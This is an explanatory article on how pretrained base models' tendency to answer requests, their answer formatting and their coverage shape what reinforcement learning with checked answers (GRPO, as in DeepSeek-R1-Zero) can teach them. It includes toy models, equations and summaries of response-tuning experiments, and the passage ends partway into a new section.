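# Instruction-following priors in pretrained language models and what reinforcement learning can reach from them

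## Base models, answer formats and reinforcement learning with checked answers

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model has not yet been trained as an assistant, but it will often read a question as a request and answer it. The instruction-following prior is the probability that it does so before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a later stage in which the model produces responses, some of them earn a reward, and training makes responses like the rewarded ones more probable. Only responses that the model produces can earn a reward, so the prior affects what reinforcement learning can teach.

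### What a base model does with a question

A question on the web can be followed by many kinds of text. In a tutorial, the answer comes next; in an exam paper, another question does; and in a forum thread, it may be a complaint. Pretraining fits the model to all of these. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, gives an easy case. After "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:", the likely continuation is "Paris", so the base model appears to have followed an instruction. In other cases, a base model may repeat the question, add a second one, or write both sides of a conversation. These are plausible continuations of the text, but they don't help the person asking.

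*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the same thing with a large model. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which was further trained as an assistant, also names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Code models can also continue past the answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) had to cut off their model Codex whenever it began a new function, because it would otherwise have kept writing more.

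A template makes a model more likely to answer the user. It is fixed text around the user's words that marks who is speaking and ends where the assistant's turn begins. Assistants use a chat template, often with special tokens as role markers, and a model can perform much worse with a different template from the one used in its training. A base model's training data may not have included such markers, but a template in ordinary prose can still work, since the most likely continuation of a dialogue that stops at the assistant's turn is a reply. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition mathematics problems to several base models and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response tried to answer the question, correctly or not, or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template.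 DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without one.

### The stages of training

The usual order is pretraining, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, selected mixture, often rich in mathematics, code and instructions. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) puts it at 5–10% of the training compute. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses, using next-token prediction on pairs of a request and a good answer. In Lambert's account, this is where a model learns formatting and the basis of instruction following. Many developers then add a round of training on human preferences, which mostly affects style. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each response and the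 result is the reward.

Base and fine-tuned models are less distinct than this order suggests, because a base model may already have been trained on instruction data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data for every training stage of OLMo 2's successor. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training another 100 billion. By their token counts, about 6% of the mid-training mixture was instruction data and about 8% was worked reasoning written by other models. The team used the name "base model" for the result of these stages and a short final one on long documents, so Olmo 3 Base had already seen billions of tokens of requests with answers.

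A developer may include such data without meaning to. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *DeepSeek-R1* that they trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on plain web pages and e-books, with no deliberately synthetic text, but that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. The strength of the instruction-following prior that a model gets from next-token prediction therefore varies between checkpoints, depending on their training data.

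### One step of GRPO

Most of the RLVR experiments on base models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper relative of an older algorithm, PPO, which needs a second network to estimate how well the model ought to do on each prompt. GRPO takes that estimate from the model's own other attempts. One step on a mathematics problem goes like this:

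1. The training program puts the problem into a template.
2. The model samples N responses to it.
3. An answer extractor, a small program, looks in each response for the final answer, for instance inside a box. The checker then tidies the notation and compares the answer with the key.
4. A match earns a reward of 1. Anything else earns 0, including a response in which the extractor finds nothing.
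5. Each response gets an advantage, its reward minus the mean reward of the group: Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄.
6. The update raises the probability of the responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) defines the advantage in this simple form. DeepSeek's version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu and colleagues recommend dropping this step because it gives extra weight to questions where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy.

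If all N responses earn the same reward, whether 0 or 1, that reward equals the group mean and every advantage is 0. The penalty for drift may still move the model back towards the reference copy, but nothing in the step favours one response over another. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, note that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes. Some training methods discard these groups. Ettinger and colleagues kept drawing new prompts until the batch was full of groups with mixed rewards. For mathematics, they also removed beforehand every problem that their base model solved in all eight of eight attempts.

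### Four responses to one question

Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 6?", the template requires the final answer in a box, and the checker reads only the box. The correct answer is 102, and the model produces four responses.

| Response | What the model writes | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 + 42 = 102, with 102 in a box | 1 | +0.75 |
| B | 60 + 42 = 102, "so the answer is 102", no box | 0 | −0.25 |
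| C | 60 + 42 = 92, with 92 in a box | 0 | −0.25 |
| D | "What is 18 × 6? What is 19 × 6?" and so on | 0 | −0.25 |

The mean reward is 0.25. The update makes A more likely and the other three less likely. It penalizes B exactly as much as D, even though B contains the right answer and D contains none. If the model had not happened to produce A, every reward would have been 0 and the correct arithmetic in B would have had no effect on training.

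The task format is the form a response must take to be scored, here a number in a box. Format competence is how often the model's sampled responses have that form: A and C do, so 2 in 4. Task competence is how often a response is correct, given that the checker can read and score it. Of A and C only A is right, so that is 1 in 2. The instruction-following prior is a looser thing than format competence. A, B and C all treat the prompt as a request and answer it, and only D does not, which puts the prior at 3 in 4. (Four samples are far too few for a real estimate.)

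The average reward is the product of the two competences, here ½ × ½ = ¼, so it is hard to tell from the score alone what a model lacks. A model that uses the box 10% of the time and is right in 80% of those cases scores 8%. So does a model that uses the box 80% of the time and is right in 10% of those cases. The first needs to learn where to write its answers, and the second needs to learn arithmetic. B counts only against format competence, because task competence is measured only on responses the checker could read. The other responses may be better or worse.

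Real models can be able to solve problems but nearly unable to give the answers in a usable format, or the reverse. Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data with special chat tokens to a mid-training run. The resulting model kept emitting the tokens when it answered, and it scored 0 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Models trained on the same data scored 49.43 without the tokens and 46.02 with the chat template in ordinary text. The team attributed the drop mainly to failed answer parsing, and the tokens are unlikely to have removed the model's ability to do arithmetic. Raschka points out that a response can also be perfectly formatted but wrong, which is the more familiar case.

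The extractor affects all of this because it determines which answers count as readable. A strict string match can reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Until 2025, developers commonly applied supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so a model had usually learned its answer format before it received any reward. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base without supervised fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues suspected that human-written examples restrict what a model explores, partly because people tend to leave out how they checked and reconsidered their work.

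Because the model had not been fine-tuned, the template had to get it to answer at all. DeepSeek used a paragraph of plain English describing a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant first thinks and then answers. The template specifies separate pairs of tags for the thinking and the answer, gives the question, and ends where the assistant's reply would begin. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 responses sampled for each.

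The reward had two parts of equal weight. The accuracy reward required a correct final answer in a specified place, such as a box. The format reward went to responses that put their reasoning inside the tags, whether or not the answer was right. If the example above had a similar format reward, with one point for using the box, the totals would be 2 for A, 0 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. The mean would be 0.75 and C would have an advantage of +0.25, so the update would reinforce a wrong answer because it was in the box. However, the model can still learn the format from a group with no correct answer, provided that some responses use it and some don't.

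Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Unreadable responses count as failures in a score like this, so the curve alone doesn't show how much of the early rise came from learning the format. Training on checked answers also didn't make the model good at following instructions in general, which involves much more than producing the format a checker needs. R1-Zero got 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of whether responses respect explicit instructions such as a word limit. An intermediate version of the related model DeepSeek-R1, after fine-tuning on thousands of conversational examples, got 71.7% on IF-Eval but only 59.0% on AIME.

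The recipe spread quickly, and by the end of 2025 Ettinger and colleagues were describing RLVR from a base model as the standard large-scale benchmark for new reinforcement learning algorithms. Later projects often kept the template and the format reward with small changes. For example, in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models with an adapted template and gave the format reward half the weight of the accuracy reward. The choice of template can change the results a great deal.

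### Counting success over several attempts

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model always fails a problem or only usually does, and this difference matters a lot for reinforcement learning. Researchers commonly measure it with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Chen and colleagues used pass@k to evaluate Codex on 164 programming problems with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

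To estimate pass@k, they drew n samples per problem (n ≥ k), counted the c correct ones, and averaged 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. For the four responses above, n = 4 and c = 1, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The more obvious formula, one minus the failure rate to the power k, is biased and gives 0.44 here.

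When k equals the group size and the template and checker are the same, pass@k is the expected share of problems on which a GRPO group contains at least one correct response. Liu and colleagues used pass@8 similarly, to test whether a base model was ready for reinforcement learning, because a model that never samples a correct answer gets no reward to learn from. All the models they tested passed. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, described R1-Zero similarly in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, saying that training moves the right answer to the top if it is already among the base model's fifteen or so most likely guesses.

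Learning the answer format can produce the same pattern without any improvement in mathematical ability. If the earlier model, which uses the box 10% of the time and is right in 80% of those cases, has these rates on every problem, its pass@1 is 8% and its pass@16 is about 74%. Training that only taught it to use the box every time would raise pass@1 to 80%.

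## Theory: how the starting probability of a behaviour limits what reward can reinforce

Two models can both score 8%, one because it seldom puts its answer in the box and the other because its arithmetic is poor. Reinforcement learning changes them in different ways. The toy model below shows why, though it is only an illustration because it reduces a whole language model to two numbers.

### Format and task as two separate dials

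Let f be format competence and q task competence, so that the expected reward is p = fq. Suppose that a separate logit sets each of them: f = σ(a) and q = σ(b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the expected reward has these slopes along the two logits:

- format: ∂(fq)/∂a = f(1 − f)q
- task: ∂(fq)/∂b = fq(1 − q)

The format slope divided by the task slope is (1 − f)/(1 − q), so the format slope is larger whenever f is below q. With f = 0.2 and q = 0.5, the slopes are 0.08 for format and 0.05 for task. Each contributes to the reward gain from a small gradient step in proportion to the square of its slope, so format accounts for about 72% of the first improvement. Of the two 8% models, the one with f = 0.1 and q = 0.8 has slopes of 0.072 for format and 0.016 for task, and these values are swapped for the one with f = 0.8 and q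 = 0.1.

Both slopes contain the factor f, so if a model uses the box once in a thousand responses, reward barely moves either logit, however good the model's arithmetic is. Adding a separate format reward with weight w changes the expected reward to fq + wf and raises the format slope to f(1 − f)(q + w), which is positive even when q is 0. With equal weights, as in R1-Zero, the slopes in the example are 0.24 for format and 0.05 for task.

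Real models may learn format even faster than this, because boxing the answer is the same habit on every problem, while getting the answer right takes different knowledge on different problems. A single q does not capture that difference.

### The chance that a group carries a signal

These slopes are averages over unlimited sampling. In GRPO, a group of N responses carries a signal only if its rewards differ. If each response independently earns the reward with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ and all N succeed with probability pᴺ. The chance that a group carries a signal is therefore

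1 − (1 − p)ᴺ − pᴺ.

The table gives this chance for groups of eight with q = 0.5. The last column adds a format reward of equal weight.

| f | p = fq | Groups with a signal | With a format reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 33.7% | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 90.0% | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 99.0% | 99.7% |

The model is equally good at the task in every row, but about twelve in thirteen groups are wasted at f = 0.02, compared with about one in a hundred at f = 0.9.

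The formula applies to each problem's own p, not to the average across problems. A model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest averages 1%, but all the samples in any group get the same reward, so no group provides a training signal.

When p is small, a group of N responses has roughly an Np chance of containing a success, so doubling the group size doubles that chance. But a fixed budget of responses then fills half as many groups, so the expected number of groups with a success stays about the same until Np gets near 1. Beyond that, the extra responses mostly add successes to groups that already have one. The number of groups with a success seems to matter in practice, since Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* that the number expected before training predicts which runs learn a rare behaviour.

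DeepSeek's version of GRPO gives more weight to a rare success because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A single success among eight responses gets an advantage of √7, about 2.6, instead of 0.875. If no response in the group succeeds, every advantage is still zero.

### Common behaviours get the larger push

A model usually has more than two ways to respond. Suppose it chooses behaviour i with the softmax probability πᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the behaviour's own logit, and that behaviour i earns rᵢ on average. The expected reward is J = Σⱼ πⱼrⱼ. Raising zᵢ increases πᵢ at the rate πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and decreases each other πⱼ at the rate πᵢπⱼ. Adding up these effects on the reward gives

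∂J/∂zᵢ = πᵢrᵢ − πᵢ Σⱼ πⱼrⱼ = πᵢ(rᵢ − J).

So the push on a behaviour is its probability times its advantage over the average reward. Here is an example with three behaviours, for which J is about 0.381:

| Behaviour | Probability | Reward | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, common and fair | 0.600 | 0.5 | +0.0715 |
| B, common and poor | 0.399 | 0.2 | −0.0721 |
| C, rare and perfect | 0.001 | 1.0 | +0.0006 |

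C is the best behaviour, but the update raises A's logit more than a hundred times as much as C's. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, C becomes slightly rarer at first even though its logit rises. With exact gradients, C would still become the most likely behaviour eventually, but a real run estimates the gradient from samples and may stop sampling C long before then. The same product matters when the rewarded behaviour is bad. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage from a checker error tracks its trigger's advantage times the trigger's initial frequency.

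### The optimum under a penalty for drift

Recipes that penalise drift from the starting model π₀ maximise

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over responses y from π of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). The weight β sets the price of drift.

The best policy has a closed form. Let

π\*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective into β log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So π\* is the unique optimum, and its probabilities are proportional to the base probability times exp(reward/β). Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, derive the same formula for rewards of 0 and 1, with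 their β standing for the inverse of this one.

With such a reward, the optimum multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, which raises a success probability of 0.01 to about 0.995 but a probability of 0.000001 to only about 0.02. The limit depends on the strength of the penalty, β. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and the one-in-a-million behaviour reaches a probability of 0.998. With no penalty, the best policy always succeeds, as long as the starting probability is above zero.

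Finite sampling also limits what reward can reinforce, and lowering β doesn't remove this limit. R1-Zero's training run drew about 5.3 million responses. A behaviour with probability one in a million would appear about five times, unless training on something else made it more common. The optimal policy may give the behaviour nearly all the probability, but the run would contain almost no examples of it to reinforce.

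Conversely, a behaviour that never appears in a large test may still be within reach of the optimum. Wu and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 8,192 independent attempts leave a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.00037 on the success probability. At β = 0.1, the optimum would raise a probability of that size to 0.89. About one in 340 groups of eight attempts would contain a success, so learning would be slow but possible.

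In the formula, every correct response becomes more likely by the same factor at the optimum, so pass@k can't fall for any k. Yet in the released models that Wu and colleagues compared, reinforcement learning made more questions unsolvable than solvable. The cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as finite samples, parameters shared between questions, or test questions that differ from the training ones.

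### Coverage and the cost of exploration

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied how much work an algorithm must do to get close to this optimum. Their coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, of the optimum's probability to the base model's:

C = sup π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x).

C is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance. For the earlier example with β = 0.1, C is about 100 when the starting probability is 0.01 and about 21,600 when it is one in a million. The second number is far below a million because the optimum succeeds only 2% of the time. C can never exceed e^(R/β), where R is the range of the reward.

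Foster and colleagues count two costs separately: how many responses the algorithm samples, and how many rewards it asks for. Their lower bound on sampling rests on these assumptions:

- Each response has a fixed list of d features φ(x, y), and training adjusts only a weight vector θ. The policies have the form π_θ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β).
- One of these policies is the optimum.
- The algorithm finds out a response's features only by sampling that response, though it may sample from any policy in the class.
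- Rewards have a range of 1, and θ has length at most 1.

Any algorithm that works on every problem of this kind with a coverage coefficient of at most C and at most Y possible responses needs either at least Y/8 reward queries or on the order of min(C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2)) samples. Y grows exponentially with the length of the response, so making Y/8 reward queries is usually infeasible.

The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response. An algorithm can either search for weights that make this response likely, which takes a number of tries that grows exponentially with d, or sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about C draws. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that every task with poor coverage is this hard.

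However, poor coverage doesn't have to increase the number of rewards an algorithm needs. Foster and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, XPO, that comes within ε of the optimum using on the order of d²/ε² rewards, whatever the coverage, but nobody knows how to run it in reasonable time. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, also needs few rewards, and it runs in time polynomial in C. It draws many responses from the base model but obtains a reward only for those whose features differ from the ones it has already scored. Later it uses the scores to steer its sampling towards promising responses.

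GRPO, by contrast, scores everything it samples. The most similar method in the paper is Online DPO, which does the same. Poor coverage increases both the running time of such a method and the number of rewards it needs, which is at least on the order of min(C, e^(R/β)). A better training loss wouldn't necessarily fix this. Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no algorithm can be efficient in both rewards and running time in this setting if it explores only with policies from the class. SpannerSampling avoids this limit by filtering and reweighting its samples, which lets it explore with policies outside the class.

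Exploring token by token, rather than over whole responses, can make the problem much easier. The token-level version of C is the largest ratio for a single next token, given the text so far. It can be 2 or less when the ratio for a whole response of H tokens is 2ᴴ, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 tokens. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time depends on the token-level C. The algorithm must be able to restart from partial responses, and the optimum must have a simple token-by-token form. The second condition doesn't follow from the earlier assumptions.

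Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse a simple policy-gradient algorithm that is closer to the usual training method, again with fixed features. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response and that the features separate its tokens from the wrong ones by a margin γ. For prompts on which the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least α, about 1/(αγ²ε) updates are enough to raise the expected probability to 1 − ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and the share of such prompts, so halving α doubles the bound.

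If the base model does no better than uniform guessing, a reward for the final answer alone may require on the order of kᴸ queries, where k is the number of possible tokens and L is the response length. A reward for each correct token reduces this to about Lk. For six-digit answers, that means 60 queries instead of a million. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also show that better pretraining can't always solve this problem. In their worst case, the base model either does no better than uniform guessing on some prompts or has had enough labelled examples to reach the target error without reinforcement learning. Real tasks often fall between these two cases. For example, some base models succeed 1% of the time.

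### How pretraining produces coverage

Next-token prediction doesn't aim at coverage, but Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show that it tends to produce it. They measure coverage with a whole curve instead of a single worst-case ratio. Let π_D be the distribution of the training data and π̂ the trained model. For a number of attempts M, the coverage profile is

Cov_M = P[π_D(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ M],

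where prompts and responses come from the data. It is the share of the data's responses that the model makes at least M times too rare, so a low value is good. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value, measured against a policy that does the task well, is necessary and sufficient for best-of-M sampling, in which a checker picks the best of M responses. They don't prove the same for GRPO. They say that researchers think GRPO needs some form of coverage, though the reasons are less well understood.

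The training loss gives only a weak guarantee of coverage. Cov_M is at most KL(π_D‖π̂)/log(M/e), but this KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so it tends to grow with length. If the divergence is 5 and the target is to miss at most 10% of responses, the bound requires around e⁵⁰ attempts (more than 10²¹), which makes it useless in practice.

The main theorem does better. It assumes that the data distribution is one of the distributions the model class can represent, and that training finds the model with maximum likelihood on n independent examples. Then for M ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

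Cov_M ≲ (1/log M)·inf_ε{log 𝒩(ε)/n + ε} + (log 𝒩(c log M) + log(1/δ))/n.

Here c is a constant, inf_ε means taking the most favourable ε, and 𝒩(ε) is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to within ε in log-probability. The first term is the usual error from learning with limited data, and it shrinks as M grows. The second accounts for responses missing from the data because there were too few samples. Neither term explicitly contains the response length, although the size of the model class may still depend on it. The proof uses the fact that a model that gives many training responses probabilities M times too low loses about log M of log-likelihood on each of them, so it can't be the maximum-likelihood model.

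Real pretraining uses stochastic gradient descent and doesn't find the exact maximum. Chen and colleagues show that, for linear models, plain gradient descent with a fixed step size can give coverage that worsens with length, and that normalising the gradients removes this dependence. In their experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence kept improving while coverage got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore not be the best one to sample from many times.

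The theorem doesn't guarantee that a model can produce every rare behaviour in its training distribution. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.001 and the training data are 500 tosses. There is a 61% chance that all of them are tails, in which case maximum likelihood gives heads a probability of 0 and the KL divergence is infinite. The coverage profile is only 0.001, the true probability of heads, so the model has excellent coverage by this measure even though it will never produce heads. Similarly, a model with good overall coverage may never use an answer format that makes up a tiny share of the corpus.

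The theorem is useful only if the data also contain good responses, and Chen and colleagues assume that they do. If a tenth of the data's responses to a prompt are correct, for example, a model that covers the data will produce correct ones reasonably often.

### Whether training can leave the base model's support

People sometimes summarise results like these by saying that reinforcement learning can't leave the base model's support, the set of responses with positive probability. This is literally true but rules out almost nothing. As Wu and colleagues point out, a softmax with finite logits gives some probability to every token, and so to every finite string that the generation rules allow. The support therefore already includes a correct proof of every theorem that has one. The exception is the common practice of discarding unlikely tokens during sampling, which reduces the probability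 of some strings to zero.

A useful version of the claim needs a threshold, such as success at least once in some number of attempts, and whether an ability counts as new depends on that number. Wu and colleagues tested a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on a puzzle about colouring graphs with 20 vertices. In a single attempt, the model solved essentially none of the puzzles, while a version with prolonged reinforcement learning solved 88%. Without that training, the model solved 90% when it had 4,096 attempts at each puzzle.

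Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu use "off-support" in a stricter sense, to mean that the base model is not significantly better than uniform guessing. They compared Qwen3-8B-Base with the finished Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The finished model did better across most of the difficulty range, but on the hardest problems the estimated probability of success was zero for both. This is weak evidence for a barrier, because the estimate can be zero when success is rare but possible, and comparing two released models doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

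A more serious objection to the claim is that training can raise the probability of behaviours the model never sampled. If each behaviour had its own logit, this could happen only when other behaviours became rarer. But in a neural network, behaviours share parameters. In a linear softmax model, an update on a sampled response y with advantage A changes the weights by ηA(φ(y) − φ̄), where η is the step size, φ(y) is the feature vector of y, and φ̄ is the average feature vector. The score of another response y′ then changes by ηA⟨φ(y′), φ(y) − φ̄⟩, which is positive when A is positive and y′ has the features that set y apart from the average.

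In the toy model, this can matter a lot. Suppose a model uses the box on 20% of algebra problems and 0.1% of geometry problems, with q = 0.5 on both. Only about 0.4% of geometry groups of eight carry a signal. Suppose training on algebra alone then raises the algebra box rate to 90%, and the geometry logit rises by as much as the algebra logit. The model now uses the box on about 3.5% of geometry problems, and 13% of geometry groups carry a signal, although no geometry answer has yet earned a reward.

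Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues observed a stronger case in small models that play text puzzles. Each obstacle has a usual tool, and after repeated failures it is better to switch to another. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one obstacle during reinforcement learning. Its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points, because switching had often earned rewards on other obstacles.

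This doesn't contradict the lower bound of Foster and colleagues. Their policies also share parameters, but in their worst case, the responses that are easy to sample give almost no help in finding the hidden one. Whether a real task is closer to that worst case or to the puzzles depends on how the network represents the task, and the base model's output probabilities alone aren't enough to determine that.

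A behaviour that is too rare to reinforce at first can also become common enough during training. Suppose a solution needs two independent steps, each with probability 0.001, so the whole solution has probability one in a million. If training on easier problems reinforces the first step until it is nearly certain, the probability of the whole solution rises to about 0.001, and about one in 125 groups of eight samples will contain it. A checkpoint's reachability, the highest performance that a given procedure and budget can attain from it, therefore depends on the other problems in the training set as well as on the starting probabilities.

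## Base models examined without reinforcement learning: what they already know about answering requests

The calculations above take a model's starting probabilities as given. For a real base model, researchers have to find out how readily it answers requests. They can do this without reinforcement learning in four ways:

- They can sample responses to a plain request and count how many answer it. Only this test measures the instruction-following prior directly.
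- They can put a few example answers in the prompt. A model that then answers well is able to produce such answers, but the examples have shown it what they look like.
- They can take two finished responses and check which one the model gives the higher probability after the request. The model doesn't have to write either of them.
- They can fine-tune the model briefly on data that doesn't connect requests with answers. If it then answers requests, the connection probably came from pretraining.

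A base model can do badly on the sampling test and well on the others. Suppose that after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a model gives 99% probability to text that isn't an answer, such as a request for a cake recipe. It gives 0.99% to a tiramisu recipe and 0.01% to a good answer to some other request. When sampled, it answers about once in a hundred attempts, yet it gives the right answer 99 times the probability of the wrong one. If fine-tuning makes every kind of answer 1,000 times as likely relative to other text, the probability of the tiramisu recipe rises to about 90%, even though the fine-tuning data didn't show which answer goes with which request.

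### Training on responses alone

Researchers had already turned base models into assistants with very little data. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on LIMA, a curated set of about 1,000 requests with answers. Lin and colleagues then replaced fine-tuning with URIAL, a prompt containing a few example exchanges. Both methods pair requests with answers, but Hewitt, Liu and colleagues removed the pairing in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024).

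Ordinary instruction tuning minimises the average of −log p(response | request) over the examples. Hewitt and colleagues' version, response tuning, replaces each request with an empty string and minimises −log p(response | empty string), so the model is trained on good responses without the requests they answer. In a blog post about *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt says he expected this to produce a nonsense model and ran it only to make sure that it didn't work.

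Researchers tuned Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024 on the 1,030 LIMA responses alone, without the instructions, and compared each with the same model tuned on LIMA's instruction-response pairs. A language model judged which response was better, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The response-tuned models won 43.3% (Llama) and 43.7% (OLMo) of the comparisons, while the untuned base models won 2.4% and 4.7%. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to teach a model which response belongs to which request, although paired data still gave somewhat better results.

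Hewitt and colleagues checked two other ways the training data could have revealed the connection between requests and responses. The first was the template, whose markers contain the words "user" and "assistant". With the meaningless labels A and B instead, response-tuned Llama still had a win rate of 41.8%. The second was that some responses begin by restating the request. GPT-4 identified 99 such responses in LIMA and rewrote them without the restatement. OLMo then had a win rate of 43.3%, though the results varied more between training runs.

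Despite their low scores, the base models could still answer sometimes during reinforcement learning. Hewitt and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, whereas GRPO samples. If a model starts an answer with probability 0.3 and another question with probability 0.4, greedy decoding always produces the question. In GRPO, about 94% of groups of eight sampled responses would contain at least one that starts as an answer.

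### Ranking the right response above a random one

To explain why response tuning works, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether base models already rank responses correctly. They took requests and answers from Alpaca, a larger instruction-tuning set, and checked how often

p(response | request) > p(response′ | request),

where response′ is the answer to a different, randomly chosen request. A model that ignored the request would get 50%. Base Llama got 80.4%, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning, and OLMo got 74.5% before and 74.3% after. So instruction tuning didn't improve this ability, and the base models' failure to answer must have some other cause. The tiramisu example gives a likely one: text that isn't an answer at all has most of the probability.

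The test is easier than it sounds, though, because a model can pass it without representing the first piece of text as a request. A recipe for tiramisu shares words and subject with a request for one, so any model that has learned that text usually stays on topic will assign the recipe a higher probability than advice about car insurance. The test is also too hard in one respect, because the inequality compares the probabilities of whole responses, and a short irrelevant response can be more probable than a long relevant one just because it has fewer tokens.

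Staying on topic may be enough for much of what people call instruction following. When someone requests a recipe or a biography, on-topic text in the style of an answer will often be acceptable, but "What is 17 × 6?" has only one correct answer.

### Training on one narrow task

Response tuning still exposes the model to a wide range of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues next fine-tuned the same two models on narrow tasks whose outputs would be bad answers to most requests, using 374 to 1,000 examples per task. The table shows these models' win rates against models tuned on LIMA.

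| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for the poetry-tuned Llama, but in its table of results that is the mathematics figure.)

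A model tuned only on poems will write a recipe when asked for one, so fine-tuning doesn't have to show a model the full range of good answers. However, its answers were noticeably worse than after response tuning. The poem data also still paired requests with answers, such as "Write a poem called" followed by a title and then the poem. Such pairs may teach the model to respond to text in the user's position.

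Chess was the exception, because after tuning on player ratings followed by the moves of a game, both models replied to almost anything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this is partly because so few opening moves are common, which makes the start of the output very predictable.

Each solution in the mathematics data ends with four hash signs and the final number. On questions that resembled the training problems, the tuned model wrote in the style of those problems. On most other questions, it wrote an ordinary answer but still added four hash signs and a number, even though the format made no sense there. The spread of this format fits the toy model's assumption that boxing an answer is one habit shared across problems, at least for supervised fine-tuning.

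### Three hand-written rules

If such different kinds of training all lead to instruction following, the change they need to make may be simple. Earlier work by Lin and colleagues also suggested this: according to the blog post, the base model would have chosen about 78% of the tokens in an assistant's responses, and about 92% were among its top three choices. But working out which tokens to change could still be hard, just as a weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves but have difficulty finding the other 5%.

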